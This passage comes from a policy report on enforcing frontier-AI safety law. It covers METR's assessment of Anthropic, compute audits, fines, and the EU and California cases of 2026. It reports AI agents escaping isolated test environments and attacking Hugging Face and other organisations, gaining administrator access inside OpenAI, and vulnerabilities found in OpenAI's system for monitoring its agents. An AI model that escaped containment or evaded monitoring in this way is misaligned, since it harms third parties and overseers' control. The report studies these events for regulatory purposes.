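| Anthropic's capability index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
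| The same index, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the current acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it, but that other factors had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these polls little weight, and they show that people's impressions of their own productivity can differ greatly from the pace at which models improve.

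Outsiders cannot check how METR reached its overall judgement. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redacted evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

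The reason for the redactions is plausible, since a list of the most productive training improvements would be valuable to any competitor. But an outsider would find it hard to tell whether evidence was withheld for that reason or because it was embarrassing. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Readers therefore know what kinds of evidence are missing, but they have to trust METR about what that evidence showed.

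Redaction on this scale is not inevitable. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a study of the risks from AI agents inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. A study of research speed, however, probably touches more trade secrets than a study of misbehaving agents. Access can also uncover specific faults. Bot Mutiny reports that, in a three-week exercise, METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected live systems, but METR has not verified this.

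In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small, too close to Anthropic's staff and too dependent on Anthropic's permission to be a real check on the company. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

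The November assessment supports much of this criticism. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, though a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety, and METR could only report this. METR also recognised that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Even so, it published conclusions that were less reassuring than Anthropic's own and that readers could not have got from the company's August report.

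Evaluators would be in a stronger position if the law guaranteed their access, because a company could not then end it when it disliked a question. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. Articles 91 to 93, as Christoph describes them, cover requests for information, evaluations and corrective measures, so a permanent presence would probably need new legislation or the companies' consent. Consent would matter even more because many of the developers' offices are in the United States.

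Staffing would limit how far the EU could take this. METR's assessment took about 27 person-weeks, a little over half a working year for one person, to answer one question about one company. At that rate, about a dozen people could check five leading developers once a year on the four risks that the Code always requires developers to assess. Doing the same for each of the 30 or so new models above 10^25 FLOP that Kumar and Manning forecast for 2026 would take about 70 people. On these rough figures, which leave out lawyers and everyday supervision, the AI Office's 36 evaluators could probably look closely at a few companies but not at every model.

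### Whistleblowers

Employees can report things that no official or auditor thought to ask about. The Illinois act bars developers from retaliating against covered employees who disclose violations, and from using contracts or internal rules to prevent disclosure. Large frontier developers must also provide a reasonable way to report concerns anonymously inside the company. California defines covered employees as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer outside that group who saw falsified test results might have to rely on general whistleblower law.

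People who work with AI providers can use the European Commission's confidential whistleblower channel, and members of the public can also submit complaints, as Yicai reported. These channels help a small office focus on likely breaches. A tip is rarely enough to prove a breach, but the AI Office can follow it up by requesting a particular document under Article 91. A company will find it much harder to give a vague answer to that request than to a general question about its safety practices.

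Whistleblowing depends on somebody noticing a problem and being willing to risk their career to report it. There are only a handful of leading developers and their specialist teams are small, so a company may be able to guess from the contents of an anonymous report who wrote it. Some faults also go unnoticed because nobody ran the test that would have revealed them.

### Measuring training compute

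Whether a developer has any of these duties often depends on a compute figure it calculates itself. Outsiders can estimate the figure, but their estimates can be far off, as Kaplan's disclosure about Claude showed. Outsiders cannot verify Kaplan's account either. Anthropic says compute and training information is too commercially sensitive to publish in full.

Illinois requires audits only of large frontier developers, so a company that wrongly puts its largest model at 9 × 10^25 operations, below the state's threshold, never has to hire the auditor who might find the mistake. The AI Office is better placed to check, because it can send an Article 91 request to any provider of a general-purpose model, including one that says it is below the threshold for systemic risk.

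An independent measurement would start with the hardware. Suppose that a company declares 8 × 10^25 operations, and a cloud provider's records show that it rented 40,000 chips for 100 days, each capable of 10^15 operations per second. At full speed they would have performed:

40,000 × 10^15 × 8,640,000 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 operations

The declared figure implies that only about 23% of this capacity went into the model. At 40%, the total would be about 1.4 × 10^26, above the American threshold. The company might have an innocent explanation, such as frequent breakdowns or other work on the same chips. To check it, an auditor would need logs of which jobs ran on which chips, how efficiently they ran and which model they contributed to.

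The auditor could then compare the result with the calculation from the model's size and training data. For pretraining, the auditor would check the number of parameters in use and the number of tokens against the training code and logs. Reinforcement learning needs a separate count, because the model also performs operations while it generates the answers that the training procedure scores. The auditor would also have to trace any earlier model that the developer trained further, since California and Illinois include that computing in the total.

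Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the company's own figures for how it allocates compute, and says that embedded evaluators will monitor such measures. Such monitoring would be useful, although the check that Anthropic dropped during METR's assessment concerned the same subject. A company's division of compute between research and safety also does not show how much went into any one model.

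Google owns much of its hardware, so it could supply both the declaration and the records that support it. An auditor would need evidence harder to alter later, such as chip deliveries and a data centre's electricity use. Electricity records could show that 40,000 chips were busy for 100 days, but the auditor would still need Google's job logs to learn which model they were training.

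## Penalties and the first enforcement cases

The EU can impose by far the largest fines. Its maximum for a single violation by a company of OpenAI's size is more than a thousand times California's. By early December 2026, however, the EU had only sent questions to the leading developers, while California's attorney general had sued one of them under two general laws that predate ChatGPT by decades.

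### What each law allows

| Law | Maximum fine | Who can seek it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Attorney general |

Illinois also relies on civil penalties. The bill New York's legislature first passed in June 2025 set maximum fines ten times as high as those in the amended act.

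The EU's €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million, because above that level 3% of turnover is the higher amount. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in theory face a fine of 30% of that. In practice, the Commission has to find that the company acted intentionally or negligently, keep the fine proportionate, and consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The same maximum applies whether a company neglects its safety duties or gives officials a misleading answer.

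The Commission can also require a company to withdraw a model, which could cost much more than a fine of 3% of turnover if the model is its main product. But the AI Office cannot yet enforce the rules against every model. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

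Under SB 53, the size of the fine depends on the severity of the violation. The attorney general can fine a large frontier developer that fails to publish or send a required document, misleads people about catastrophic risk, fails to report a critical safety incident or breaks its own safety framework. These fines don't apply to smaller frontier developers. For example, a company with revenue of $400 million must still publish a report when it releases a frontier model, but the attorney general cannot fine it under SB 53 for failing to do so.

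### Whether a fine deters

Economists usually treat deterrence as a comparison. A company has a financial reason to break a rule if its gain exceeds the expected penalty:

expected penalty = probability of detection and punishment × size of the penalty

OpenAI's reported revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was about $10 billion, or $40 billion at an annual rate. Three per cent of the annual figure is $1.2 billion. A $1 million fine is 0.0025% of the annual figure, or about 13 minutes of revenue.

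Suppose a company of this size could earn an extra $30 million by skipping a month of safety tests. The EU's maximum fine would cancel that gain, on average, if the chance of punishment were at least 2.5%. In California, a single maximum fine of $1 million would leave the company $29 million better off even if punishment were certain. The state would have to prove 30 violations, and obtain the maximum fine for each, to cancel the gain.

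This is only an illustration, and several of its numbers could be far off:

- The EU fine depends on turnover in the previous financial year. If a company's revenue has doubled since then, the maximum is half what its current sales would suggest.
- The Commission has not yet fined a developer of a general-purpose model, so nobody knows how close to the maximum it will go.
- SB 53's limit applies to each violation. A company that ignored its framework at ten releases might have committed ten violations or many more, depending on how a court counts them.
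- The probability of punishment is a guess, and so is the gain. Revenue says little about the profit from a particular shortcut.

Comparing a fine with a company's revenue can also exaggerate or understate how much the fine would hurt. For example, $1.2 billion would pay for only about nine days of the computing that OpenAI planned to buy in 2026. But a small fine can come with larger consequences. If a company is found to have lied about its safety tests, it could lose government contracts, and the finding could help others sue it and lead legislators to pass a stricter law.

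The comparison also leaves out the people a breach harms. If officials would trace a $1 billion accident to the company responsible only one time in ten, the fine would have to be $10 billion for the company to take full account of the harm. None of these laws allows a fine that large against any current AI developer with OpenAI's revenue or less. Raising the chance of detection also increases the expected penalty, and is probably more useful here. A company that expects to be caught has a reason to fix a fault early, while a very large but rarely imposed fine may mainly give it a reason to hide the fault.

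Deterrence also assumes that someone at the company considers a breach before it happens. Staff who don't know that their models have escaped a test cannot take the penalty into account. But they can decide how much to spend on containing and monitoring those models, and the first enforcement cases centre on that decision.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. City & State Pennsylvania (2026) reported that the tests involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they got onto the internet and broke into the production database of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets.

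About 700 agents took part in an attack that lasted roughly two and a half days, according to the California filing described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Axios had put the number of escaped agents at more than a thousand. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. They accessed five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on other customer-facing models, datasets or applications.

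On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed what it called an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press). In a longer report on 26 August, the company acknowledged that the models had also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure. It said the incident had not affected customer data, presumably meaning its own customers' data.

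In a similar case, Anthropic's Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. In both cases, the people affected had no contract with the developer and had not agreed to take part in a test.

### The EU's first requests

The AI Office first used its formal powers in the week of 24 August, three weeks after it gained them, when it asked AI developers to detail their safety practices. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed this in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, which included developers of the "most advanced" models but not every provider, because the Commission had already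 been in close contact with some of them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether they had received a request.

The requests covered how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies how they were complying with copyright rules. Many of them had published little or nothing about their training data, or had ignored informal questions.

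Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, reports that the document was titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their top-tier duties. A company that ignores such a request does not face an immediate fine, but according to Euractiv, the Commission can send another, and a company that fails to answer that one risks a penalty.

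OpenAI and Anthropic were named later, on 9 October, when the German news agency report *KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026) stated that the Commission had demanded information from both after several cyberattacks by out-of-control AI systems. The AI Office's scientific panel held a special meeting on such incidents the same day, according to the European Commission. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Virkkunen told the panel the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, and that one topic was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

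It is not entirely clear whether the two companies received their first requests in August or October. Stanciuc dates them to October. But the topics Virkkunen listed in October (security, external evaluation and monitoring) closely match those in the August interview, and both companies develop some of the most advanced models. Most likely, they were among the August recipients and the Commission then asked them more specific questions about the incidents. According to Constantin's summary of the Euronews report *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), both companies had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office considered insufficient.

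A further round of questions followed in November. According to a Commission spokesperson cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), officials asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security in response. They also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The first question means that the Commission did not yet know how many times the models had escaped, four months after the best-known case.

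Citing unnamed sources, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into both companies, which could begin that month or in January. Stanciuc reported that a spokesperson would say on the record only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies". Some campaigners want it to move faster. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urged the EU to use all its powers, up to fines and removal from the market.

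### Whether the AI Act covers a model still in testing

A formal investigation would raise the difficult question of whether the AI Act applies. The Act exempts "research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market. Both companies' models escaped during testing, and the lawyers Constantin cites think the exemption covers such tests. On this reading, the Commission could not use the Act against such an escape, and ordinary computer crime and negligence law would apply instead.

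The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents might still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act gives this argument some support, because it requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may come from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of those models. If testing were always exempt, the word "development" would have very little effect. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, also covers a model's whole life, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the Act to something legislators left out.

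The two provisions are easier to reconcile if the result depends on which model escaped. A company that has put a model on the EU market is its provider, and its duty to manage the model's risks plausibly continues through later tests of that model. The exemption much more naturally covers a model that the company has never released and may never release. The Hugging Face attack apparently involved both GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on the EU market by then, the Commission has a stronger case over it than over the unreleased model, though it may be hard to establish which model each agent ran on.

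The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, so it fits an unintended escape poorly, even though Hugging Face's database was real.

OpenAI could also argue that a fine for conduct in July would be retroactive, because its duties under the Act already applied then but the Commission's power to impose fines did not begin until 2 August. The Commission could avoid much of this dispute by investigating weaknesses that continued after August, such as inadequate monitoring, and by relying on the companies' released models. It could also fine either company for a misleading answer to its requests, without proving that the escape broke the Act.

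If the companies' reading prevails, the law will not cover the months of internal use before any model's release, which may be some of the riskiest. Under the Commission's reading, researchers may worry that any experiment on a large model could lead to an investigation. Legislators could resolve this by keeping the research exemption but stating that it does not cover a model that gets into somebody else's systems.

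### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into OpenAI in September and subpoenaed the company on 30 September. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in the San Francisco Superior Court. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the attorney general's announcement of the suit, argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

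The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The state has yet to prove these allegations at trial.

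Bonta presents the attack as part of a pattern. According to the complaint, OpenAI's agents also got into databases of widely used code, informational websites and foreign government databases of health information, and some gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. Xinhua reports that, according to the state, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27.

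The gap between 80 and 27 matters more for the claim that OpenAI misled the public than for the claim that it broke a reporting rule. Readers who saw 27 cases could reasonably have thought that escapes were about a third as common as they were. But the gap does not by itself show that OpenAI broke a rule. The 80 incidents may range from an agent that briefly reached a forbidden website to the attack on Hugging Face, and no law requires a company to publish every one of them. The gap also suggests that the chance of detection can be low when outsiders rely on what a developer chooses to publish.

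The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so. Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that since July the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions.

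Other companies have the same problem, as Anthropic's incidents show, but that is a limited defence. It bears on whether Bonta is treating OpenAI fairly, but does not answer the allegation that OpenAI told the public its tests were under strict control when they were not. Settling that allegation depends largely on records that only OpenAI has.

The state alleges that OpenAI's practices and its statements about safety violated the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights shared by a community or a large number of people. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. The state also seeks restitution, any profits from the violations, and a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

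The size of the penalty will depend on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 80 incidents once, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them, less than half of one maximum fine under SB 53. If it counted each customer who received a misleading statement, a million customers would bring the total to $5 billion. The profits could also be large or almost nothing, since it is hard to say how much OpenAI made by testing its models carelessly. The court orders are probably the more important remedy, because a judge could require specific changes to how OpenAI isolates and monitors its models.

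### Why SB 53 is not one of the claims

Bonta did not sue directly under SB 53, the California law written for this kind of company. The complaint's caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's public nuisance provision, and the penalties that Xinhua lists do not include SB 53's $1 million penalty.

SB 53 could still play a part in the case. The Unfair Competition Law's ban on "unlawful" practices covers breaches of other laws, so the state could argue that OpenAI competed unfairly by violating SB 53. The complaint's opening paragraphs do not mention SB 53, but they allege that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. Both allegations resemble breaches of SB 53, and the resemblance would be close if those policies were part of the safety framework that SB 53 requires.

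One likely reason to avoid a direct claim is that SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. An escape that injures nobody does not count unless the model's deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Nobody is known to have been hurt in the Hugging Face attack, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The law may therefore not have required anyone to report what is perhaps the best-known case of AI agents escaping their developer's control. The state would also have to show that the experimental models were frontier models, which depends on training compute figures that OpenAI has not published.

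The general laws have no compute threshold and no list of catastrophic harms. They also let a judge order a company to change its conduct, whereas the main sanction in SB 53 is a fine. But they are vague. OpenAI can argue that an attack on one company does not interfere with a right the whole public shares, or that its statements about safety were too general to mislead anybody. A court has to decide, with almost no precedents, what counts as reasonable care in testing a model, and a decision could take years.

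Supporters of light regulation can take some encouragement from the case, which suggests that existing law already covers dangerous conduct by AI developers, even when a company has fully complied with a frontier statute. Other states seem to agree. In the summer, a coalition of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws, City & State Pennsylvania reported. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* presents the letter as a demand for transparency. According to Boone, at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm that ChatGPT had allegedly done to children and other users.

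But these general laws mostly work after something has gone wrong, and the plaintiff has to find out what happened. Even with a subpoena, Bonta did not get a full list of the incidents, according to the complaint. If SB 53 had required OpenAI to report every escape into someone else's systems, the state would have had that list before it sued, or grounds for a simple case about missing reports. The two kinds of law therefore support each other, because a specific statute can make a company produce records and commitments, and a general one can punish conduct that legislators did not foresee.

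In August, OpenAI called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*), though it had previously opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The change may be sincere, but it would also make commercial sense, because a developer can plan for a detailed statute with capped fines much more easily than for a nuisance claim in which a judge could rewrite its testing procedures.

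### Private suits and complaints

Private groups have also tried to hold developers to these laws. In February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI disputed the allegation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The group could publicise its allegation and take it to the attorney general, but only the attorney general can seek a fine under SB 53.

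On 12 November, four days before California sued, a coalition of online safety and consumer advocacy groups filed a much more ambitious case, asking a court to halt further development by five leading AI companies, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). If the groups won, the court would in effect impose a pause, which no legislature has been willing to do.

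The groups will probably find this harder than Bonta would. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. A private claim over a public nuisance requires a special injury that the general public does not share. Fear of a future catastrophe, even if well founded, does not obviously meet either requirement. Hugging Face could more easily show that OpenAI's agents had caused it a loss, but a court could compensate Hugging Face without stopping anyone from training a new model. Judges may also hesitate to halt an entire industry's research because of incidents at two companies.

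## Supervising a few powerful companies

Regulators have aimed most of their enforcement at OpenAI and Anthropic, and only a few other companies could take their place. A food inspector can close one restaurant among thousands without much political trouble, but an official who acts against a leading AI developer faces a company that knows far more about its product, can spend far more on lawyers and may supply the official's own government. These advantages can weaken supervision. However, a small group of companies is also easier to watch closely, which is why some people compare AI developers with large banks.

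### How companies shape the rules

The leading companies and their trade associations did not all take the same side on the state laws and the EU's Code of Practice:

| Text | Support | Opposition or objections | What happened to the disputed clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Anthropic endorsed the bill; Meta called the signed law a positive step | OpenAI and the trade association TechNet | Lawmakers added compulsory outside audits in July 2025, then removed them |
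| New York RAISE Act | Anthropic and OpenAI, once the governor had agreed to sign a lighter version | Industry groups, especially to outside audits | Lawmakers removed the audits, the whistleblower protections and the ban on unreasonably risky releases |
| Illinois SB 315 | Anthropic and OpenAI | TechNet, to the audits | The yearly audit stayed |
| EU Code of Practice | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed | Meta refused to sign; industry argued that outside evaluation went beyond the AI Act | Outside evaluation stayed, with exceptions |

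CSIS traces the audit clauses through successive drafts and describes the opposition to New York's as fierce. Industry strongly disliked the clauses, and both California and New York dropped theirs while companies were lobbying against them. (Dougherty reports that New York kept a single audit for companies that newly qualify, but this probably refers to an earlier version.) The removals look like regulatory capture, but legislators may also have doubted that anyone could carry out the audits well.

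The Illinois law is harder to explain as regulatory capture. TechNet's representative told a committee that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The objection has some merit, since auditors have no agreed measure of a safe model. Lawmakers kept the audit anyway, and the bill passed the House unanimously and the Senate with only five votes against. OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer had told senators that the company preferred federal rules but thought aligned state laws could set a national direction. A company that expects regulation has good reason to support one version of it in three states, so we can't infer much about whether the law is weak from OpenAI's support.

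Companies also influence laws by supplying information that legislators lack. CSIS finds that Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI gave their views on all the main schemes. Many of the same academics and campaign groups did too, and some of them shared philanthropic funders. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, where he insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". Companies were therefore never the only organised groups giving their views, and legislators did not simply copy their drafts. For example, the model law Anthropic published in 2025 had no requirement to secure model weights, while all the other schemes CSIS compared had one.

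The influence of money is harder to trace. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a new political fund with more than $100 million. The fund later campaigned against Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026. Spending by rivals may partly cancel out over whether to regulate, but this is less likely on matters where the companies agree, such as keeping the details of their training methods secret.

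Publishing drafts and companies' comments on them would help outsiders judge this influence. For example, they could see whether a company that called an audit requirement unworkable had proposed a better check or had only asked lawmakers to delete the requirement.

### Hiring and dependence

Many of the people who can test a frontier model work at the companies being regulated, which pay much more than the regulator does. An official who hopes to move to one of these companies may avoid offending it. Regulators also hire from the companies, and a former employee may still see problems the way the company does.

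The public evidence for this in AI consists mostly of individual careers. Dean Ball went from the White House to OpenAI, and one member of METR's team at Anthropic had turned down a job at the company. Neither case shows that anyone changed a decision. Regulators also have a reason to hire from industry, because a former employee knows where a company keeps its test records and which answers are evasive. A ban on such hiring would leave the AI Office, which already has few technical staff, with even fewer. A waiting period before officials can join a company they have supervised seems a better rule.

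Dependence on the companies for access is probably the larger problem. CAISI and its British counterpart test models mostly by agreement with developers, so they have a reason to be tactful even if none of their staff want to work for one. The AI Office has a legal right of access, so it is under less of this pressure. Universities are another source of expertise, and academics led much of the work on both the Code and California's expert report.

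### Governments as customers and investors

In the summer of 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. OpenAI's revenue is now about $40 billion a year, so its contract is worth at most 0.5% of one year's sales. OpenAI therefore needs the contract less than the government needs OpenAI. An army that has built its planning tools on a model will not want another agency to order the model withdrawn.

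Governments have a wider stake in the industry's success. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that roughly 40% of the US stock market was tied to AI, and that a record one-third of the country's wealth depended on the same shares. A rule that slowed the leading companies could therefore reduce pension savings and tax receipts. Officials also fear falling behind China. European governments have had similar motives. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties on foundation models with codes of conduct. France hoped at the time that Mistral would become a European rival to OpenAI.

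The White House's response to the summer's escapes fits this account. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

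But the same administration forced Anthropic to switch off two models in June and, as described below, resisted the companies' request for an antitrust exemption. Being a customer also gives a government power, because it can write security tests into a contract and stop paying if a company fails them, without waiting for a new law. The danger is that it will use this power for other purposes. The Defense Department labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over the limits the company set on military uses of its models. Keeping purchasing and safety enforcement in separate agencies, with published reasons for each decision, would make it easier to tell purchasing decisions from safety enforcement.

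### Threats to withdraw a model

A company can threaten to leave a market if the rules are too strict, and a regulator can threaten to remove a model if the company breaks them. Either threat works only if the other side believes it, and carrying it out can cause large losses.

In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act. Within days he said the company had no plans to leave. Leaving would be hard to justify financially. If European customers provided a fifth of a company's $40 billion in revenue, leaving would cost it $8 billion a year in sales, so even a $100 million compliance bill would not justify it. A threat to withhold a single product is more believable. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its multimodal Llama models in the EU because of regulatory uncertainty, which cost it little because it gave the models away.

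The regulator's threat has a similar weakness. If the Commission withdrew a model that hospitals and tax offices used every day, much of the immediate harm would fall on those hospitals and offices. The American export order of June 2026, which made Fable 5 unavailable to everyone for almost three weeks, suggests that a government will sometimes accept such harm. But Fable 5's users could switch to other companies' models. A regulator could not so easily remove the models of all five leading developers over a shared fault.

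Regulators can threaten smaller steps more credibly than a full withdrawal. The AI Act lets the Commission restrict a model as well as withdraw it, so the AI Office could ask a company to stop taking new customers or to disable the model's ability to run code. It could also ask companies to keep an earlier, well-tested version ready for hospitals and other essential users, so that officials could remove a faulty model without cutting them off.

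### One company's practice as the standard

Without an independent safety standard, regulators tend to look at what the leading companies already do. The state laws require frameworks that several developers had been publishing voluntarily, and CSIS cites an Oxford study that found considerable overlap between company frameworks and the Code. If only five companies do this work, a company's own practices can become a large part of the standard it is judged against.

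Martino Lena gives an example of how the standard could fall. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor reliably. It released the model anyway, treating the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard, and said it would not accept a further loss of monitorability. If officials accept that decision without comment, the next company can cite it as normal practice.

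Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that imitation can also raise standards, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He writes that when new recruits told rival companies they had chosen Anthropic because of a responsible practice, those rivals almost always became more interested in that practice. He offers no figures, and he has an obvious stake in the theory. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei may be sincere but points out that Anthropic is leading the race it warns about and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company also gains when its own practice becomes law, because its rivals must then pay for changes it has already made.

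In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm they would have avoided with working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the American appeals court held these tugs' owners liable because a whole trade can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A judge in California's case against OpenAI could reason the same way about isolating test environments. Regulators can also choose the best practice on each point from different companies, for instance how one developer secures its model weights and how another reports incidents. They need records from several companies to do that, and there are few enough companies that regulators can realistically read them all.

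### Why a small group may be easier to supervise

The European Central Bank directly supervises a little over a hundred large banks and assigns a team to each. The teams talk to managers all year, so they can notice when a risk officer has left or a report has become vaguer. Supervisors also compare banks, for example through stress tests in which each bank estimates its losses in the same hypothetical recession, so an unusually optimistic estimate stands out.

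There are far fewer frontier AI developers than large banks. A regulator could give five companies the same confidential biology test, with the same rules for drawing out a model's abilities, and ask about any result that differed sharply from the others. It could compare how long each company took to notice an escaped agent. It would also know whom to call in an emergency. If there were 500 developers, it would have to rely on forms and random inspections.

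There is some evidence that close supervision of banks works. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which receive more attention from supervisors, with similar banks in districts that have bigger ones. The more closely supervised banks had less risky loans and steadier results, and did not grow more slowly. The comparison is fairly convincing, though it concerns an industry with long records of what goes wrong.

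Amodei made the same comparison with banks when he promised embedded evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Karpf replies in the newsletter *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. This backing is the main difference between them and METR, which can publish criticism but cannot order Anthropic to do anything. The AI Office has the legal powers but no permanent presence inside the companies.

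Supervisors can also find problems without getting them fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that its staff had found serious weaknesses but had not made the bank correct them quickly enough. Bank supervisors have agreed measures, such as capital as a share of risky assets. AI supervisors have no equivalent measure, which makes it easier for a company to dispute their concerns and for them to delay action. Setting deadlines in advance would help. For example, a company that had not repaired its monitoring system within 60 days might have to stop running agents with internet access until it did.

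### What happened under the EU's platform laws

The EU already supervises a small group of very rich technology companies under two other laws. The Digital Services Act (DSA) has a threshold of 45 million monthly users, and the Digital Markets Act (DMA) restricts how "gatekeepers" treat competitors and business customers.

The DMA also uses size to decide who has the heaviest duties. The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets all of the following conditions:

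- annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last one;
- the same core service in at least three member states;
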